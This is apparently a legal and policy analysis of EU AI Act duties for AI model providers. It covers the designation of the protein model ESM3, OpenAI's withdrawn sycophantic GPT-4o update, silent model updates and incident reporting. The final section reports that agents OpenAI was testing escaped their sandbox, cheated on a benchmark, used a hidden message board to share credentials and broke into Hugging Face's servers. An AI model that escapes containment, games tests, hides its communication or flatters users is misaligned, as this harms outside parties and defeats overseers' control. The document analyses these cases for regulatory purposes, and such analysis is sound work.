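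The finding's implications for the Anthropic models already on sale are less clear. If they rely on the same classifiers, the finding concerns safeguards on which their earlier justifications may depend. Those justifications could still hold, because a filter that is too weak for a more capable model can be good enough for a less capable one, and Amodei's statement concerns only the more capable ones. Checking this would require comparing the new test results with the safety margins in the existing Model Reports. Anthropic can do that now, and the AI Office could if it asked for the results.

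## ESM3: bringing a model under the stricter rules after release

A duty to reopen a risk assessment only helps if the provider had to make one, and providers of models below the stricter tier did not. If someone discovers after release that such a model is more capable than its training compute suggested, the Commission can move it into the stricter tier by designating it. ESM3, a protein-design model, shows how this could work and why it may fail.

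### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order, called the sequence, largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines the protein's function. ESM3, developed by the company EvolutionaryScale, works with sequence, shape and function together. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers turned all three into tokens, hid a random share of them and trained the model to fill in the gaps. A user can therefore supply partial information, such as a fragment of the sequence and a keyword for the desired function, and ESM3 generates the rest.

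To test ESM3, the team asked it for new versions of the protein that makes some jellyfish glow. The first round of laboratory work produced a dim version, which the team refined into a bright one in a second round. The bright protein's sequence is only 58 per cent identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein, a difference that the team equates to more than 500 million years of natural evolution.

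ESM3 comes in three sizes. The compute figures are from Hayes (2025), the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*:

| Version | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (open) | 1.4 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7% | 0.03% | Free download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 25% | 0.25% | Through the developer's interface |
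| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1,070% | 11% | Through the developer's interface |

Only the large version passes the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and none comes near the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's consultation draft had a lower threshold for general-purpose models, 10^22 according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The medium version would have passed that threshold, but the open version would not.

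### The argument about misuse

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the stricter duties should cover ESM3 but currently do not. It divides a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon.

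Small improvements at several steps can compound, because an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If, for illustration, the chance of success at each of the four steps rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing the whole chain roughly doubles, since (0.6 / 0.5)^4 ≈ 2.07. But if attackers almost always fail at another step, such as getting access to a laboratory, their overall chance of success remains tiny even after doubling. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to reality. Peppin and colleagues, whom the paper cites, think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

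Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation, without experiments. Their case also relies on the open version, because anyone can copy it, and this reliance causes two problems that they do not discuss.

The developers deliberately weakened the open version of ESM3. According to Hayes, they removed 10.6 million sequences related to viruses and listed toxins from the training data, and also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about them. In their tests, its predictions about viral proteins became substantially worse, while those about other proteins hardly changed. Outside experts who reviewed the model before release agreed unanimously that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, though the developers had asked them to review it.

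Model size also matters a great deal. Qureshi and colleagues write that the core functionality is the same in all three versions, but in one difficult design test in the supplement, the large model solved about 66 per cent of the tasks after fine-tuning, while a model of the open version's size solved 19 per cent. The version that anyone can download is therefore much less capable than the one that made ESM3 notable. The larger versions are available only through an interface with safety filters.

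New findings could change this assessment. For example, someone might show that retraining the open version on the missing data is cheap and restores the capabilities the developers removed. That would be relevant to designation, which depends on what the model can do.

### How designation works

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission put a general-purpose model in the stricter tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Recital 113 of the Act's preamble, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, covers models found to meet that tier's requirements where this previously "had either not been known" or the provider had failed to notify the Commission. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts.

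It has to take seven criteria into account, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example, and the state of the art for each type;
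- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training and how well it learns new ones;
- its reach in the EU market, which counts as high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex sets no weights or minimum scores for its criteria. None of them concerns how well a model's safeguards hold, so a jailbreak would count only if it revealed previously unknown abilities.

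The provider doesn't have to report such a discovery. Under the European Commission's guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify, at least until the Commission adds other indicators. If a company learned that a model it had trained with 10^24 FLOP had alarming new abilities, it could keep this to itself without breaching that duty. The Commission would have to find out from its own monitoring, the Scientific Panel or published research.

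If the Commission designates the model, the stricter duties apply from the moment it informs the provider, whereas they are backdated for a provider whose model passed 10^25 FLOP and who failed to notify the Commission.

A provider that disagrees with the Commission's designation of its model has fewer options than one whose model crossed the compute threshold, which can argue its case when it notifies the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. If the Commission designated a model on 1 February, the provider could first ask on 1 August. If the Commission then upheld the designation on 1 November, the provider could not ask again until the following 1 May. The Commission must take each request into account but does not have to carry out the reassessment.

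A provider's request for reassessment must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The provider therefore can't use it to argue that the Commission was wrong from the start, and would have to ask the EU courts to annul the decision instead. Reassessment suits a provider whose model has since fallen behind the most advanced ones.

### Why ESM3 may fall outside the definition

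All of this applies only to general-purpose models. The Annex's opening words refer to determining that "a general-purpose AI model" has equivalent capabilities, so the Commission must establish that ESM3 is general-purpose before it can consider how dangerous it is. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act leaves open whether ESM3 is general-purpose, but that the guidelines settle the question.

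They first consider whether ESM3 meets the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. It clearly meets one part, since other software can build on it. Another part requires "significant generality", which the Act does not define, and the recitals in its preamble support either reading. Recital 98 states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. Recital 99, however, gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical example. The Act also does not say whether several tasks within protein science amount to a "wide range of distinct tasks".

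The guidelines narrow this considerably, because their indicative criterion depends on language as well as compute. The Commission justifies the emphasis on language by saying that it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. This evidently refers to human language, which ESM3 does not read or write in the ordinary sense. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to simulate weather or physical systems, which, like ESM3, are powerful within one field.

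The open version of ESM3 meets neither half of the criterion, so dropping the language requirement would not bring it in. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but that figure is for the large version. The open version used about a four-hundredth as much, which is below the threshold.

### Do the guidelines settle it?

The paper's conclusion that the guidelines offer "no clear regulatory pathway" is too strong. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the European Commission, and they contain an exception that the paper does not discuss. A model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, therefore treats the criterion as a rebuttable presumption.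 EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines or explain why it has not, but the Commission could treat ESM3 as general-purpose without departing from them.

The harder objection is that the Act was never aimed at specialised models. Qureshi and colleagues can cite Annex XIII and Recital 110 in reply, but both are weak evidence because they concern models that are already general-purpose. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which could refer to a chatbot that can also read protein sequences. Recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. Recital 98 is better evidence, but taken literally it would also cover a weather model with a billion parameters, which the Commission excludes.

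Whatever one makes of the language test, ESM3 is probably outside the definition because its tasks all concern proteins. To a biologist, predicting a protein's shape and inventing a new protein are different jobs. But a chess program that played games, composed puzzles and annotated old matches would also do several different jobs, and hardly anyone would call it general-purpose. The Commission could still argue that ESM3 meets the definition, since "distinct" is vague and protein design has far more uses than chess, but the provider would have a good chance of winning in court.

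If so, new evidence of danger would not bring ESM3 under the stricter rules. A study proving that ESM3 makes an attack much easier would be relevant to whether its risks are systemic, but it would not make the model any more general. The Act lets the Commission respond when a broad model turns out to be more capable than it seemed, but gives it no equivalent power over a narrow one.

### Proposals to change the rules

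Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which can be combined. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 now, the option they consider easiest in the short term. It could revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for generality within one field. The EU could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria whether or not it is general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though these controls do not currently list biological models.

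Of these options, only amending Article 51 deals with the underlying problem within the Act, but it is also the slowest. Export controls would not address misuse inside the EU.

Changing the compute threshold would not solve the problem either. To cover the large ESM3, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 to about 10^24 FLOP, and even then the presumption would apply only if the model were general-purpose. The lower threshold would also cover many ordinary language models. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

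Most proposals to revise the 10^25 threshold have other aims. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried that the threshold would soon cover too many models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worries that it will miss important ones, because developers increasingly improve their models by methods other than larger initial training runs, such as letting them compute for longer before answering. Caputo wants regulators to also monitor data, algorithmic advances and the compute used in answering. The Act's preamble, as given in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, already allows for some of this by calling for the threshold to be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability benchmarks.

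A separate threshold for biological models would be more precise. A 2023 US executive order set one at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. The large ESM3 model was above it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP by early December 2026. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should show any designation, though it can withhold confidential information. The Commission also does not appear to have changed the threshold. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) were still in their original version of 18 July 2025 when the paper on ESM3 came out, and no revision seems to have followed. The Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the designation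 procedure.

Even a successful designation might not affect ESM3 for a while. The developers released it in June 2024, so the August 2027 deadline for older models would probably apply.

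## Unannounced updates: when a changed model needs a new assessment

A provider can also make its risk assessment out of date by changing the model. Providers retrain models already in use, and adjust the filters and instructions around them, to fix flaws or add abilities. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must finish a new assessment before it releases a change that would materially undermine its earlier justification. The signatory therefore has to predict what the change will do, and OpenAI got such a prediction wrong in April 2025.

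### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

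The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce more of what scores well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

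OpenAI had also tested the combined version. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own model specification has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

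By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", to list their known limitations, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when the metrics are good.

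Since then, the Act's duties have come to cover new models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

The Code probably would not have stopped the same update today. Sycophancy is a propensity, and a material change in propensities is one of the Code's grounds for a new assessment. But the change has to undermine the case for accepting a systemic risk, and the closest of the four fixed risks is harmful manipulation. A model with hundreds of millions of users that reinforces whatever they already believe could fall under that risk, even though it pushes them in no common direction. More importantly, OpenAI had little reason from its tests to expect a material change. A signatory with the same results could have concluded in good faith that it did not need a new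 assessment before release, though that conclusion would have been much harder to defend by Sunday night.

### One model, many versions

The European Commission's guidelines treat anything a provider does to a model after its main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o during its first year in ChatGPT, and under this approach each update produced a version of the same model.

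According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's preliminary guidelines would have counted a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it took more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a third of the general-purpose threshold then proposed. Orrick notes that in the final text, the compute test for a new model applies only to modifications by other companies.

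Under the final rule, a provider can't escape its continuing duties by renaming an update. But an update, however large, is not a new placing on the market, so it doesn't automatically require the full assessment that comes before a first release. Whether it needs one depends on what the provider considers material.

The rule also affects older models. The guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline to a model placed on the market before August 2025 "throughout [its] entire lifecycle". A provider that substantially retrained such a model in late 2026 would apparently still have until August 2027 to comply.

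An update can, however, move a model into the stricter tier. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold for systemic risk, and later trains it further with 2 × 10^24:

9 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The total compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, so the provider would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines tell providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life for this reason.

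### When another company changes the model

Different rules apply when a company modifies a model that it did not develop. In the Commission's view, the company becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A practical indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

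For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which a company that modifies it becomes a provider is 1 × 10^25 FLOP. A modification that uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP is a fifth of that threshold and 6.7 per cent of the original training compute.

Sometimes the company does not know the original figure and has no way to estimate it. The limit is then a third of the relevant threshold in the rules: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For the same 3 × 10^25 model, this gives:

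| Compute for the modification (FLOP) | Share of the original | Original compute known | Original compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | 6.7% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 | 17% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Provider | Provider |

The middle row is a little unfair to the modifier, whose duties there depend on how secretive the original developer is.

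A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, according to the European Commission's FAQ. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the original provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

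It is not always obvious who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the developer usually keeps the resulting parameters on its own computers. The guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be important in deciding whose modification it is.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. That is fair to companies of different sizes, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning a model of 400 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of harmful examples takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original training compute in this example. Such training could still badly damage the model's safeguards. This problem is worst for models anyone can download. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue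 that a small modification had significantly changed the systemic risk, but companies will reasonably base their plans on the figure.

### Can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

Users noticed the change in GPT-4o within days because it was so blatant. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, and compared it with the prompt after the rollback. Researchers and regulators need a better way to detect such changes.

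Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what providers disclose. They define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour for users without corresponding public disclosure. The definition covers much more than retraining:

- changes to the model itself, including quantisation, which stores its parameters at lower numerical precision to save computing power;
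- changes to the system around it, such as the system prompt, safety filters, tools, or the routing that decides which model answers a request;
- differences between a company's chatbot and the programming interface (API) that it sells to developers, and switches of model in the middle of a conversation.

The study covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven services that host models, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI. One researcher scored the nine developers on 29 questions, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. The second author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions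 about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

| Practice | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 |
| Public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Numerical safety results published | 7 |
| Developers can choose a fixed version that will not change | 5 |
| Changelog flags changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| Safety report names the exact version tested | 1 |
| Outsiders can confirm that the model in use is the one tested | 0 |

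Companies reliably announce new models but are much worse at reporting changes to existing ones. Only three or four of the nine companies document changes in how their existing models behave (the paper gives both numbers).

GPT-5 illustrates the gap in the last two rows. OpenAI's safety report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers call versions with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not match one set of names to the other. Anthropic comes closest to closing the gap. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released version, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions. Reporting the highest figures is a sensible, cautious choice for a risk assessment, but it makes them harder to check.

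Hosting services add more variation. Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. Among the hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, which lets a tester confirm later that nothing has changed. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably take this as evidence that better disclosure is technically possible, at least for a host. Such disclosure would be harder for a large developer that routes requests between several models and filters.

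Contracts can also hinder outside testing. The study counts six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking (comparative tests of their models). That count is somewhat high, because only Cohere's terms restrict it explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to build or support competing products, which could deter some testers, but an academic who measures refusal rates is not really a competitor.

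A bigger limitation is that the study measures disclosure, not updates, so it cannot show how many silent updates took place. Its most striking example of a changing model is DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", a name that pointed to successive versions across ten releases in nineteen months. The researchers know this from DeepSeek's public release notes, so the changes were not really silent, though a developer who never read the notes could have missed them.

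The study also considers only public information. The AI Office, which receives signatories' Model Reports, may know which version a company tested even when nobody else outside the company does. But it may not hear about changes the company considers immaterial.

According to the study, only one of the seven developers with a chatbot, Mistral, includes chatbot changes in its changelog for developers. This is weak evidence of whether OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to tell ChatGPT's users about updates, because it could tell them elsewhere.

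### Three triggers instead of one

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms like "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability**: if a change shifts benchmark results or refusals beyond a set limit, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider does a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift**: if answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit, the provider updates its documentation.
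- **Component**: if the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool, it records this in a disclosed log within a fixed period.

They give no firm numbers for the limits. They also propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

With these triggers, OpenAI might have missed the sycophancy at the capability stage, since its existing tests looked fine. The drift trigger would have been more likely to catch it if the fixed prompts included people asking for emotional support or advice on bad ideas. The Sunday-night repair would have needed only a log entry. This seems about right, though companies could learn to keep their results steady on the fixed prompts while behaviour elsewhere changed. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

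The proposal would need some legal work because it links the capability trigger to both Article 55 and Article 25. Article 55 fits, but Article 25 concerns high-risk AI systems and would not normally apply to a model.

### What people need to know about a change

Even a complete public log would be of little use to most people. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses users who have learned from experience when to trust a system. After an update, the same input may produce a different output, and the users can't tell why. The information may not exist, may be in a document they never see, or may be too technical for them to use. Ferrario and Hatherley reject both disclosing every update, because the important ones would get lost, and disclosing none. Stopping updates wouldn't solve the problem either, because an unchanged system gradually becomes less accurate as the world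 changes.

Their main example is an invented AI system that helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months, the hospitals' scanners get new software, and the provider retrains the system to match. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and nobody tells the doctors. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the change keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system still met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

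Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider measure several aspects of the system at deployment and after each update, and tell users about the update if the measurements have moved further than a chosen limit from their starting values. In a made-up example, accuracy rises from 93 to 94 per cent and the transfer rate for patients over 75 rises from 30 to 38 per cent. The differences of 1 and 8 percentage points add up to 9, so with a limit of 5 the provider would have to disclose the update, even though it would seem to be only an improvement if judged by accuracy alone.

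The rule also catches slow drift because it always compares the model with its starting values. If each update raises the transfer rate by 2 points and nothing else changes, the third update brings the total increase to 6 points, which is over the limit. But if a provider restores the original version, the distance falls to zero and the rule requires no disclosure, even though users who have adapted to the newer version face another change. Comparing each update with both the original and the last version that users knew about would solve this.

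The doctor needs a short on-screen notice that names the affected patients, the hospital's managers need a summary, and an auditor needs the full record with test results. Ferrario and Hatherley are writing about high-risk systems, which have a defined purpose, and their approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. OpenAI or Google can't know which shifts in behaviour matter to each of the thousands of products built on their models. The practical split is for the model's provider to report how behaviour has changed, and for the maker of the hospital's tool to work out what this means for stroke patients. The Act's duty to keep documentation current for downstream firms supports such reporting by the provider, but it doesn't require an alert when the model changes.

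### Repairs that cannot wait

The strictest policy would require a full reassessment before every change, and its main drawback would be slower repairs. OpenAI removed the sycophantic version within about four days of completing its release. If it had needed a full assessment before changing the system prompt or restoring the old version, the Code's usual minimum of 20 business days for evaluations would have left users with the faulty version for at least four weeks. The same delay in fixing a security flaw would give attackers at least four weeks to exploit it.

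A quick repair such as a new filter can block legitimate questions or create another vulnerability. Restoring an earlier version is usually safer, because the provider has already assessed it and knows how it behaves in use, but this doesn't help if that version has the same flaw.

The objection about delay is much weaker for planned updates. Five major updates a year, at 20 business days each, would require about 100 business days of evaluation. A large company can manage that, especially as the Code lets it reuse earlier results that still hold. It could not fully assess every small change to prompts and filters, which it may make weekly. A workable rule would therefore require a full assessment before a planned retraining that could affect the systemic risks, but allow companies to release urgent repairs after quick tests, with a deadline for the fuller assessment. Without the deadline,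 companies would have an incentive to call every update urgent.

Publishing every repair in detail could help attackers by showing them which filter had changed and perhaps why. The public log could give just the date and the affected component, and the company could give the AI Office the details in confidence. If the office later investigated an incident, it could determine which version was running at the time and whether the company had assessed it.

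## The Hugging Face break-in and the duty to report serious incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do this. Providers in the stricter tier must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the damage was of a kind the Act covers and whether the duty extends to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

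### How the agents got out

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs and work through a task on its own. These agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the company ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. Agents running on a research model, which only a small number of OpenAI's staff used, carried out most of the break-in. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

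The agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They had also used this service as a message board to share notes, login details and working techniques. Once online, they looked for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

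The agents were cheating, and they had a reason to, because some of the test's tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Difficulty may also explain part of this gap, because agents spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that working longer made them more likely to find and use the board.

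OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving each other notes in the package service |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
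| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the package service. OpenAI discovers that they have administrator control and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8–9 July | Agents build a new message board and get back onto the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents' activity in its own systems |
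| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Other accounts of the detection differ. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports, citing Reuters' sources, that OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging Face published its post. OpenAI says its staff read the post and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. It says they connected the attack to OpenAI three days later, after the alert about their own systems. The two accounts agree on the main point, that Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out.

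The alert of 19 July concerned a serious breach in its own right. The agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Its report deserves some caution because the company is describing its own failure, but the account is unusually detailed and includes plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. The company also let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the models had behaved and publish their own assessment.

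### What providers must report, and by when

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not put a number of days on this. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. Commitment 9 of the Code gives signatories, OpenAI among them, deadlines that depend on the harm. The right-hand column applies them to a provider that learned of its model's involvement on 20 July, as OpenAI did:

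| Harm | First report due within | From 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's parameters | 5 days | 25 July |
| A person's death | 10 days | 30 July |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 4 August |

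The deadlines start to run when the provider becomes aware, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. OpenAI's evidence on 20 July easily met that standard, because the login details in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, the first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence that it was involved, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The analysis of root causes can come later. The signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, so after a first report on 25 July, a second would have been due by 22 August.

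A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. If that resolved the incident, the final report was due by 23 September. But OpenAI was still rebuilding the security of its research systems in late August, so it could reasonably argue for a later date.

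Signatories also have to collect information before anything goes wrong, because by the time they learn of an incident, the records may be lost or scattered. At OpenAI, for example, one team had seen the message board in May and responders came across it again in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand what it meant.

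An earlier deadline may have applied. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the service was its own, that it took the service offline the same day, and that it knew of no harm to outsiders. This makes the event look more like a near miss, which signatories need not report separately. A report would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, though the AI Office might have asked why the tests resumed on 7 July.

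### Did the harm qualify?

Nobody died or fell ill because of the break-in, which rules out the first of the four harms in Article 3(49). The second is serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face probably does not count as critical infrastructure, and even if it did, the agents copied data and took control of machines but did not put the platform permanently out of action.

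The third is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents used Hugging Face users' login details and took some rows from private datasets. If those rows contained personal data about people in the EU, the incident could qualify. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that most of the year's reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data were unaffected, but this does not show whether the data taken from Hugging Face included personal data.

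That leaves serious harm to property or the environment, and only property is relevant here. The Act does not define how much damage is serious, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the definition's terms are vague. The closest official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for high-risk AI systems. Under that draft, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), seriousness depends on the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage. By that standard the damage from the break-in looks modest, because the agents copied the code without destroying it and a company can rebuild its servers. The case for serious harm would be stronger if the value of confidential code counted as property that the agents had damaged.

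If only the four harms counted, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The case for reporting relies mainly on the Commission's guidelines and the Code, which both include serious cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. The Code is also open to challenge, because under its glossary the Act's definition prevails for any term the Act defines, including "serious incident". A lawyer could therefore argue that a breach has to be reported within five days only if it also caused one of the four harms.

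Under that reading, few incidents would fall into the five-day category. A breach that disrupted infrastructure already has a two-day deadline, and the theft of a model's parameters would often not be reportable at all, although the Code names it expressly. The Code's signatories have also agreed to interpret it in light of its purpose. The better view is that a signatory whose agents take over another company's servers must report it within five days. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. For a provider that has not signed the Code, the duty is much more doubtful.

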